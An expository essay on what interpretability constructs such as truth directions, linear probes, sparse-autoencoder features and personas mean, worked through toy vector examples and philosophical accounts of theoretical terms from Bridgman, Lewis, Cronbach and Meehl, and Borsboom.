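# What features, probes and personas mean in neural network interpretability, and whether they can be defined apart from their use

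## How researchers read and change a network's internal states

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers write the procedure that trains a network but do not specify what the network learns. Training produces a very large set of unlabelled numbers, and researchers use terms such as "feature", "probe" and "persona" to talk about what those numbers do. Researchers cannot observe a feature or a persona directly, so they infer it from measurements, much as a psychologist infers anxiety from the answers to a questionnaire. Psychologists call a term for something inferred in this way a construct, and the word suits interpretability as well.

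Suppose a researcher runs a language model on a few thousand simple statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false. From the model's internal numbers, she works out a quantity that is higher on the true statements, and she calls it "the truthfulness direction". Marks and Tegmark (2023) did roughly this in *The Geometry of Truth* with LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. The name may only be shorthand for her result, that the quantity was higher on the true statements in her collection. She may also expect it to be higher on true statements she has not tried. Or she may mean that the network represents truth by means of this quantity, and would do so even if no researcher had ever looked. There is also the question of whether the name would claim anything if nobody used it to explain or predict what the model does.

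Labels other than "truth" can fit the same data. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they concede that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They could rule out some alternatives, including "probable text". After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so truth and probability correlate at −0.63 over the negated city statements. Classifiers that Marks and Tegmark trained to identify probable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets of this kind. Another possibility is that truth classifiers respond only to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a test of a classifier given only the words of each statement. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish vocabulary, it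 scored 0.49, which is chance, while classifiers trained on the model's internal states scored 0.97.

The name "common belief" passes both checks. A researcher who uses it instead of "truth" will expect something different when the model processes a widespread misconception. On one view, this difference in expectation is the only difference between the two names. On another, the network represents truth, common belief or neither, and testing it on misconceptions is only a way to find out which.

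### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The list at one layer for one token position is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

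Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately. Neither overwrites the list; each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

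where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has made its addition. Researchers call that running total the residual stream. The activation at layer 15 is thus the token's initial list plus everything that fifteen layers of attention and MLPs have added to it. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

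A researcher can look in one place for the truth of a whole sentence because, through attention, the activations at the closing full stop can draw on every earlier word. Marks and Tegmark take their activations there, as do Poulis and colleagues.

### Directions and projections

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, also written as a list of 4,096 numbers. To project an activation onto a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the direction has length one, the result measures how far the activation lies along it.

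Early work studied neurons individually, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The 4,096 numbers in the residual stream are also hard to interpret one at a time, because nothing in the architecture makes one axis more meaningful than a direction between axes. These problems motivate the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

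Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Imagine a network whose activations have three numbers. Over many true statements the activations average $\mu^+ = (4, 2, 1)$, and over many false ones $\mu^- = (1, 2, 5)$. The simplest candidate for a truth direction is the difference of the class means:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = (3, 0, -4).$$

Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the same direction at length one is $u = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$. A new statement arrives with activation $h = (3, 7, 1)$. Its projection is

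$$u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 7 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.0.$$

The average true statement projects to 1.6 and the average false one to −3.4, with the midpoint at −0.9, so the new statement falls on the true side. Its middle number, 7, is larger than any number in either average, but it doesn't affect the result because the two averages have the same middle number and the direction gives that position no weight.

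### Probes

The difference of means takes two averages and a subtraction. A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains instead. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the mean activation, giving $\tilde{h}$, and then fit a weight vector $w$ so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They do this separately at every layer, and they define the fitted $w$ as the truth direction at that layer. By that definition Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 truth directions for each set of statements.

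Logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, and the difference of means can give different vectors even on the same data. Suppose, as Marks and Tegmark do, that truth lies along one direction and that a second property, which varies independently of truth, lies along another direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference from the second property, which makes $w$ a better classifier but a worse estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means does not make this adjustment. A researcher who wants to classify statements and a researcher who wants to locate a part of the network may therefore have reason to prefer different vectors.

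A high score on the training topic does not show that a probe detects what it is named for. *How High Is 0.6?* tested probes on statements of the form "x is smaller than y" after training them only on "x is larger than y". For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, accuracy was 0.07. The probe got nearly everything backwards, as one would expect if it had picked up something like "the first number is the larger". For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 0.55. Poulis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal within a single model. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities almost always ranked negated false statements above negated true ones, but the reversal disappeared in the middle layers. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes carry over well between most kinds of truth, including definitional, empirical and ethical, but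 fail on sycophantic lying.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both recipes so far need labels, so the researcher must decide beforehand to look for truth. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a separate model that someone trains on a large stock of activations, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, training minimises

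$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z) \,\big], \qquad z = f(h).$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $D$ and $b$ make up the decoder, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the collected activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, usually the sum of the absolute values in $z$, that pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and $z$ is eight times as long, $z$ has 32,768 entries, of which only a few are active for any one token.

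Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its column in $D$ is a direction in the original space. The decoder therefore rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. After training, a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a description. The formula has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether training has recovered some particular structure in the network is a separate question.

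### Changing activations

Everything up to here reads activations and leaves them alone. Researchers also edit them while the model runs and watch the output.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the three-number network, a false statement with activation $(1, 6, 4)$ projects to −2.6. Adding $\theta = (3, 0, -4)$ gives $(4, 6, 0)$, which projects to 2.4, on the true side.

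Ablation removes part of a network's internal state. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the activation's component along it, $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. The earlier activation $(3, 7, 1)$ becomes $(2.4, 7, 1.8)$, which has zero projection onto that direction. If the model then does worse at a task, that is evidence that the task depended on what was removed. Barez and colleagues warn that if nothing changes, the model may still use the information, because it can rely on a second copy elsewhere.

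A researcher can make a finer edit with an SAE by changing a single latent, which turns $z$ into $z'$, and adding only the resulting difference to the activation: $h' = h + D(z' - z)$. Replacing the activation with the decoder's output would also discard whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the researcher could not tell which of the two changes had affected the model's output.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements already marked true or false, followed by an unmarked statement that Chicago is in Canada. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored every activation. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, replacing one activation each time with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded how far the model's output shifted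 from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacements mattered in three places: at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was already computing its answer. They thought the second place probably held a representation of truth, and took the activations for their directions from there.

They then steered at those positions, using statements about Spanish vocabulary. Let $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over true and false statements, and $PD^-_*$ the same average over false statements after steering. Their score is

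$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

which is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model now calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuine truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction computed from city statements scored 0.13. The difference of means from the same statements scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. (In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap had nearly closed, at 0.55 against 0.58.)

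Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from nonfactual text, by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on text with probable and improbable endings. The direction was poor at classifying true statements, but scored 0.70 when used to steer the smaller model. They suggest this may be because truth and probability correlate almost perfectly in the Spanish statements, but list the result among those they could not explain. A direction can thus be good for changing what a model outputs about truth but bad for identifying true statements, so a researcher who calls a direction "truthfulness" has to decide which of these uses she cares about.

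A researcher might also care whether the network itself relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such reliance might develop, using a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its error in predicting later tokens. The separation was therefore useful within the network before researchers made any use of it. Whether a construct has meaning apart from its use is a different question depending on which of these uses is meant.

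### A part, an instrument and a pattern

Features, probes and personas are different kinds of thing, though researchers often discuss all of them in terms of directions.

A feature is a supposed part of the network. Loosely, the word means either a property that the network represents or the internal structure that represents it, but researchers disagree about the exact definition. If a network has a feature for truth, the feature was there before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder, and researchers can be wrong about it.

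A probe is an instrument that exists once someone has trained it, and the only open question is what it measures. A probe presented as a truth detector could classify Marks and Tegmark's statements perfectly by responding to common belief, even if the network had no truth feature. When Poulis and colleagues define the probe's weight vector as the truth direction, the same list of numbers both describes the instrument and names a supposed part of the network, so it is easy to move from describing the probe to assuming that the part exists.

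Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two approaches. Some researchers split a network into components and then ask what each one does. Others start with a human concept and search for components that match it. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an example of the first approach, and it may produce components that the researcher cannot name. Training a probe is an example of the second, because the researcher chooses a concept before looking for it in the network.

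A persona is a supposed pattern in a model's behaviour, together with a supposed internal cause. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, such as agreeing with the user, and distinguishes it from the prompt that brings it out. Researchers can measure this behaviour from outputs alone by scoring how strongly each response shows the persona and averaging the scores. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for a stable profile that can be recognised again on another occasion, which would exclude many of the characters a model can play.

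Researchers study a network's internal activations to find what causes a persona's behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Other researchers look for personas in activation space, typically by subtracting the average activation without a trait from the average activation with it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the directions for many roles and reports that the main line of variation runs from characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan to roles such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The paper hypothesises that this line measures distance from the Assistant. A model could show the behavioural pattern reliably even if the line were a poor guide to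 what produces it.

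## Four accounts of what gives a theoretical term its meaning

Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over what a word such as "electron" means when nobody can observe an electron directly, and psychologists have had much the same argument about "anxiety". Four of their answers bear on interpretability. An operationalist takes the term to mean a measuring procedure. Others hold that it gets its meaning from its role in a theory. A causal realist takes it to refer to whatever produces the measurements, and a pragmatist asks what aim the term serves. These answers lead to different conclusions about "the truthfulness direction", including whether a given network has one.

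### The term means a procedure

Bridgman, a physicist responding to Einstein, claimed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Newton had described absolute time as flowing evenly without regard to anything external, but no procedure measures time in that sense. Einstein asked what an observer has to do to find out whether two events are simultaneous, and found that the result depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman concluded that "absolute time" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that absolute time doesn't exist. Many working physicists took up his idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

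This account is attractive because every term comes with a way to apply it. Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction at a layer as the weight vector that their training procedure produces there. Anyone with the model and the statements can repeat the procedure, and the resulting vector is the truth direction by definition. The account also discourages researchers from extending a term beyond what they have tested. Bridgman regarded a concept as undefined outside the range of actual experiment, so on his view a researcher who has trained only on uncontroversial statements has not yet given "truth direction" any meaning for misconceptions.

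Bridgman's account runs into trouble when there is a second procedure for measuring something. His own example is length. A surveyor can measure a house by laying a rod end to end along it, and can climb aboard a slow street car and measure it the same way. Nobody can climb aboard a star or a cathode particle, so physicists measure those in another way, and Bridgman accepted that they are then using another concept, which strictly needs another name. By this standard, logistic regression and the difference of means give two unrelated things rather than two estimates of the truth direction. Even the same recipe would give something unrelated after someone removed a single statement from the training set. Marks and Tegmark could not ask which recipe comes closer to the truth direction, because there would be no single direction that both were estimating.

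*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a case that shows how odd this is. Researchers used GPT-4 to find comments that express "authority", one of the categories in a psychological theory of morality. When asked a separate yes-or-no question for each category, GPT-4 found about 15 per cent of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. When one prompt covered all the categories, it marked far too many comments, and only 13 to 19 per cent of its marks were correct. A strict operationalist has to say that the two prompts measure two different concepts, each perfectly. Pita concludes that an instrument whose errors reverse with the wording is not measuring authority, which makes sense only if "authority" means something besides the procedure.

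*Operationism again* gives a good reason why an operationalist can't merge two procedures just because their results agree. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly may both read 37, but the agreement means nothing without some concept that relates the two readings.

Temperature also shows how one procedure can replace another as the standard for applying a term. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how people first judged temperature by touch. People then found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch, that different observers agreed better about the mercury, and that using it made other regularities clearer. Eventually the kinetic theory, which deals with events too small to observe, explained how the expansion of mercury is related to heat. By then people trusted the thermometer over touch. They could not have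 used it to correct touch if "temperature" had simply meant what the hand feels. Physicists now use the term for both the sun and the air in a room because a theory connects the two, even though no single procedure measures both.

### The term names whatever fills a role

Perhaps the theory that makes the connection also supplies the meaning. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned that idea into a method. He writes the whole theory as one long sentence, which he calls its postulate. Some of its words are new, and the rest are words that people already understood. The old words need not be about observations, and Lewis doubted that observations have a special vocabulary. He then replaces each new word with a variable and claims only that something satisfies the result. Philosophers call this claim the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed it. The Ramsey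 sentence implies every prediction in the old vocabulary that the original theory implies.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis illustrated the idea with a detective who reconstructs a crime as a story about three people, X, Y and Z, without knowing who they are. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, the detective has been talking about them.

The three-number network from earlier is small enough to do the same for a truthfulness direction. Its activations average $(4, 2, 1)$ over true statements and $(1, 2, 5)$ over false ones. Suppose also that the later layers look only at the first number, and that the higher it is, the more strongly the network answers "TRUE". Call the first number the answer score. Let $\tau$ stand for "the truthfulness direction", a vector of length one, and let the theory have three clauses:

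1. Reading, $R(\tau)$: the average true statement lies at least 3 further along $\tau$ than the average false statement.
2. Steering, $S(\tau)$: adding $5\tau$ to an activation raises the answer score by at least 3.
3. Dependence, $D(\tau)$: after a researcher ablates $\tau$, the average true statement and the average false one have the same answer score.

The postulate is $T[\tau] = R(\tau) \wedge S(\tau) \wedge D(\tau)$. Its Ramsey sentence is

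$$\exists x\,\big(R(x) \wedge S(x) \wedge D(x)\big),$$

and whoever asserts it claims only that at least one direction does all three things. The sentence no longer contains $\tau$, so it cannot tell anyone what $\tau$ means. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed adding a conditional, $\exists x\,T[x] \rightarrow T[\tau]$: if anything satisfies the theory, then $\tau$ names something that does. Lewis wanted an outright definition:

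$$\tau = \iota y\,\forall x\,\big(T[x] \leftrightarrow x = y\big),$$

where $\iota y$ means "the $y$ such that". In words, the truthfulness direction is the one and only direction that satisfies all three clauses. If there is no such direction, or more than one, the phrase names nothing.

Four candidates show what happens:

| Direction | Gap between the averages (Reading) | Rise in answer score (Steering) | Answer-score gap after ablation (Dependence) |
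|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The direction $(0, 0, -1)$ would make a decent probe, since it separates true from false statements more widely than $(1, 0, 0)$ does. But the network doesn't use the third number when it answers, so the direction fails Steering and Dependence. The top two directions pass every test. Ablating $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, for example, turns both averages into $(3.04, 2, 2.28)$, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Infinitely many other directions also pass, including one close to $(0.80, 0.50, -0.34)$.

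So the Ramsey sentence is true of this network, yet by Lewis's definition "the truthfulness direction" names nothing in it. Carnap's conditional would let the phrase name one of the satisfiers without settling which. Lewis disliked that because it concedes too much to people who regard a theory as a mere calculating device. He thought scientists hope for a single satisfier and would call their theory false if they found two, but he admitted this is an empirical guess about how they would react. Interpretability researchers might instead keep the theory and speak of "a truthfulness direction".

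They could also strengthen the theory. Suppose one of them cares about reading and rewrites the Reading clause so that no direction may separate the averages more widely than $\tau$. Only $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ meets this requirement, and it also satisfies the other clauses, so it is now the truthfulness direction. A colleague who cares about control keeps the original Reading clause and instead requires that no direction of length one raise the answer score more than $\tau$ does. For her, the truthfulness direction is $(1, 0, 0)$. Both use "the truthfulness direction" correctly about the same network, but their vectors are 53 degrees apart.

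If they then combine their theories and insist on both superlatives, no direction satisfies the result, and "the truthfulness direction" names nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Lewis softens this by letting a term name whatever comes nearest to satisfying its theory, provided it comes near enough. That doesn't help here, because two directions are tied. The direction $(1, 0, 0)$ achieves a gap of 3 where the best possible is 5, and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ achieves a rise of 3 where the best possible is 5. Lewis recognized that a stronger theory is less likely to have several satisfiers but more likely to have none.

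One of his own examples is a machine whose behaviour someone explains by positing internal states. Each state is described only by how inputs move the machine from state to state and what it then outputs. Later, engineers learn how the machine works inside. If exactly one set of physical states follows the posited rules, it follows logically that each posited state is the corresponding physical one, and nobody has to adopt this as an extra hypothesis. Interpretability researchers can inspect every number in a network, but even complete knowledge of the mechanism does not settle what a term names if the theory that introduced it was too weak. The three-number network has no hidden parts relevant to the theory, yet the original three clauses still fit infinitely many directions.

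### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general worry in 1928, against Bertrand Russell. Russell had suggested that physics reveals only the abstract structure of the relations among the parts of the unobserved world, not what those relations are. Newman replied that such knowledge is almost empty. Any collection of things can be given any structure that requires no more things than the collection has, because one can always list pairs of its members that fit the structure, and a list of pairs is a relation in the logician's sense. Learning that some relation has the structure therefore tells us little beyond how many things there are. Philosophers later raised the same objection to Ramsey sentences, which replace every word for something unobservable with a variable. For such a sentence to be true, little more is needed than correct predictions and a large enough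 world.

Linear probes have a version of this problem. If 1,000 statements each have an activation of 4,096 numbers, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, then however the statements are divided into two groups, even by coin toss, some direction separates the groups perfectly. The claim that some direction separates these true statements from these false ones therefore carries almost no information. It is more informative to claim that the same direction also separates new true statements from new false ones, or satisfies clauses about what happens inside the network.

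Lewis does not discuss Newman, but he answers John Winnie's related proof that no theory can have a unique satisfier. Winnie let old words such as "is bigger than" change which unobservable things they apply to. Lewis keeps the application of all old words fixed, and he counts causal words such as "because" among them. In the toy theory "adding", "ablating" and "answer score" keep their ordinary meanings, so an arbitrary list of pairs cannot satisfy it. That seems to me a good answer to Newman, though it requires a theory's author to understand the causal vocabulary already. It does not rule out several real directions satisfying the same clauses. Whether this happens in trained networks, for instance because several sparse-autoencoder dictionaries fit equally well, is an empirical question.

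### A network of laws

Psychologists seldom have a theory precise enough to write out in Lewis's way, and Cronbach and Meehl proposed something looser. They held that we make clear what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws link the construct to observations, and others to further constructs. They called the whole system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law.

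Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can report that correlation without interpreting it, but calling the test a measure of "anxiety proneness" is an interpretation, and "academic aspiration" would also fit. If the test measures aspiration, an economic threat should give a different result from a failed exam. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These findings would make "anxiety proneness" look like the better name. Similarly, "truth" and "common belief" can both be names for the same direction, and misconceptions can be used to distinguish between them, as the economic threat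 can for anxiety and aspiration.

Defining a construct by a network of laws also gives a reason to distrust an instrument even when its answers are right. In the theory of morality that Pita discusses, a text expresses "care" only if it presents a sentient being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant, takes a stance towards it, and differs from cases of fairness, loyalty or authority. A language model might match human coders by reacting to words about harm, without detecting any of these conditions. Pita calls such an instrument theory-naive, because it reaches its answers without using the relations that define the construct.

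Cronbach and Meehl accepted vagueness, whereas Lewis insisted on a single satisfier. They wrote that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is once they know all the laws involving it, and that until then nobody knows precisely. Two researchers who accept different laws may mean different things by the same term. If one takes "aggressiveness" to be overt assault and the other includes repressed hostility, a result that validates a test for one of them can discredit it for the other.

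Lewis could not decide whether every new law changes the meaning of a theoretical term. If meaning follows the current theory, two physicists who disagree slightly about a constant mean different things by "electron". If meaning stays with the original theory, a historian may know more about what "electron" means than a working physicist does. He hoped for a position in between but did not know what it would be.

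### The term refers to a real cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that this attention to meaning and correlation was a mistake. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They therefore thought researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores and stop cataloguing its relations to other attributes.

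Correlations can mislead. Pita describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their judgements correlated with each other at between 0.21 and 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had taken negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Someone who saw only the agreement between the raters might have concluded that they were picking up attraction. Researchers could expose the error by adding the exchange of contact details to the nomological network, but they often have no such outcome to check against. Under the causal account, they would at least ask whether attraction itself moved the scores, which is the right question.

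It is harder to say which attribute a probe measures. A truth probe on LLaMA-2, for example, scores the activation at the end of a sentence, which depends on the words in the sentence and on what the model learned from its training text. That text depends on what people believed and wrote down, and their beliefs depend in part on what is true. Truth, common belief and frequency of assertion all exist, and each plausibly contributes to variation in the probe's score, so each could meet both of Borsboom and colleagues' conditions. Their definition applies once a researcher has settled on an attribute, but it gives her no way to decide among candidates like these.

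She can be more specific by describing the attribute she means, perhaps as the one that would still change the score if truth and common belief differed. But then she is describing a role, so the causal account relies on Lewis's. He would not have objected. He thought his definitions supported scientific realism, because a role description that succeeds picks out something real. Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory?*, likewise find common ground between Cronbach and Meehl's account and that of Borsboom and colleagues, since both, despite their differences, treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement.

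### The term serves a purpose

Carnap tried to avoid the dispute over realism. In a passage that Friedman (2012) quotes, he proposed replacing the question of whether theoretical entities are real with the question of whether scientists should prefer a language that contains theoretical terms. The second question is about which language to choose, and people make that choice for reasons.

The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane take a related view of tests, asking whether the evidence and assumptions behind a score justify a particular interpretation and use of it (Freiesleben 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Messick also considers the ethical consequences of using the score. More recently, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* has called for moving from nomological networks to pragmatic theories, judged by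 how well they explain.

This view fits much ordinary practice. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who tests applicants with blocks. He does not care whether they can manipulate blocks, only whether the score predicts something he does care about. A company that monitors a language model might treat a "deception probe" the same way. The view also resolves the disagreement over the toy network, since neither researcher is mistaken. The one who wants to read the network should use $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, and the one who wants to steer it should use $(1, 0, 0)$.

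But success at one aim doesn't reliably show what a term is about. Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text was good for steering their smaller model but bad for identifying true statements. Someone who wanted only to change the model's answers could reasonably have called it a truthfulness direction. A colleague who trusted that name and used the direction to build a lie detector would have ended up with an unreliable one.

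### The case for nomological networks in testing language models

Freiesleben discusses benchmarks, collections of tasks for testing models. Researchers often take a high benchmark score as evidence of "reasoning" or "theory of mind". People understand these words as they would when describing a person, so they expect a model that reasons well to have the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning. He argues that researchers who use the words should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account, which turns such expectations into testable claims.

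Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's account here for several reasons. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Interpretability might one day show that an identifiable internal structure produces the behaviour, but he thinks it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. A realist could refuse to attribute capabilities to models at all, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since people find capability words useful for describing and predicting what models do. A realist could instead identify the capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so the account would no longer be causal and would become something like a nomological network.

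He argues that Messick and Kane spread validity over so many evidential and ethical questions that they leave little guidance on what a test measures. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

Networks also have a practical point in their favour. Borsboom had complained that few terms in psychology have enough laws around them to fix what they mean. Freiesleben replies that researchers can build richer networks for models, because they can easily run the same model on dozens of benchmarks, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests.

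Freiesleben would have researchers write the theoretical network before the benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human cognitive abilities, and builds a reasoning score from scores on tasks such as continuing a number sequence. Across many models, reasoning scores should then rise with working-memory scores, for instance, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model does extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either a benchmark is faulty or the network is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. He concedes that the network comes from a theory of human minds and may need revision for language models, and that revising it would change what "reasoning" means.

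Freiesleben's argument is strongest for broad capabilities that nobody can yet locate inside a model. It applies less easily to directions in activation space. A direction exists in the sense that any list of numbers does, and researchers can add or remove it and see what changes, so his worry about existence narrows to whether the direction does what its name implies. Personas are closer to his own case, because a persona's name covers a broad pattern of behaviour whose internal cause is uncertain. He keeps capability words because people find them useful, so his preference for the network account rests partly on a pragmatist premise.

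### Three senses of "use"

"Use" has meant three things so far. A network uses an internal structure when that structure contributes to the network's output. Researchers use a construct when they explain or predict a network's behaviour with it. And people use a construct for practical aims, such as blocking lies or making a model more polite. Whether anyone can define "the truthfulness direction" apart from its use depends on which sense of "use" they mean.

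The term can plainly be defined without mentioning how the network uses the direction. If we delete Steering and Dependence from the toy theory and keep the strengthened Reading clause, by which no direction separates the averages more widely, the definition still picks out $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. It would do so even if the later layers ignored both the first and the third number. The definition then describes how true and false statements are arranged in activation space. People who think that a network represents truth only if it relies on the representation will say that this definition leaves out the important part. Their disagreement is about which clauses belong in the theory. Once people agree on the clauses, experiments on the network can show whether anything satisfies them.

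A direction doesn't depend on anyone using it to explain or predict, though the meaning of the phrase that names it may. In the toy network, ablating $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ would have the same effect if nobody had ever written a theory about it. Lewis's recipe produces a definition that mentions activations and answer scores but no researchers. Yet the phrase "the truthfulness direction" names that vector only because someone proposed a theory containing the phrase, and on Cronbach and Meehl's view a construct with no laws linking it to observations has no scientific meaning. An operationalist can do without explanation, because "the vector that this program returns" is meaningful even if the vector explains nothing. But that definition gives no basis for predicting anything the program hasn't measured.

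Practical aims are easier to leave out. Another of Lewis's examples is a theory that posits hormones, substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. A biologist can define a hormone by that role without wanting to treat a patient. Only the pragmatist makes practical aims part of what a good term is. They can still influence the definition when researchers choose its clauses. Nothing in the toy network required Reading to use a gap of 3 rather than 4, and a gap of 4 would have excluded $(1, 0, 0)$. The two researchers strengthened different clauses because one wanted to read the network and the other wanted to control it. After they had chosen, whether a direction satisfied the clauses no longer depended on what either researcher wanted.

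## What researchers mean by a feature

Each definition of a feature that interpretability researchers have written works like a very short theory. Few researchers have written out a theory of features in numbered clauses, as Lewis would have wanted. Some definitions mention only the text that goes into a network. Others require the network to compute with the feature, or require that editing the feature has some effect.

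### Definitions in circulation

In one common sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a review. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by defining a feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to lists of $d$ numbers. For example, the function that maps each whole-number token to its value, such as "7" to 7, is a one-dimensional feature that is active on whole-number tokens. The definition doesn't refer to any kind of use, so the number of letters in a sentence is a feature even if no network has ever represented it.

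Other researchers mean a computational primitive, which is a variable in the algorithm that the network runs. They have in mind something like decompiling, which recovers readable source code from a finished program. Engels and colleagues describe the field's aim this way in their introduction, with features as the variables and circuits as the programs that process them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) combines the two senses, treating features both as functions that recognise input properties and as fundamental units of computation. But an algorithm might need to count how often it has repeated a step, and that counter would be a primitive without being a property of the input. In the primitive sense, a feature must be a variable the network uses, whether or not anyone understands it.

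Researchers often use the word more loosely, calling something a feature if it is a salient property of the input, the network represents it, and they can manipulate the representation with sensible effects. If a researcher amplifies a latent and the model starts answering in French, her colleagues will probably accept that she has found a French feature without asking whether French is a variable in any algorithm. People decide what is salient and which effects are sensible, so this definition includes use by the researcher. It also requires that later layers respond to the edit, but not that the network relies on the representation when nobody intervenes.

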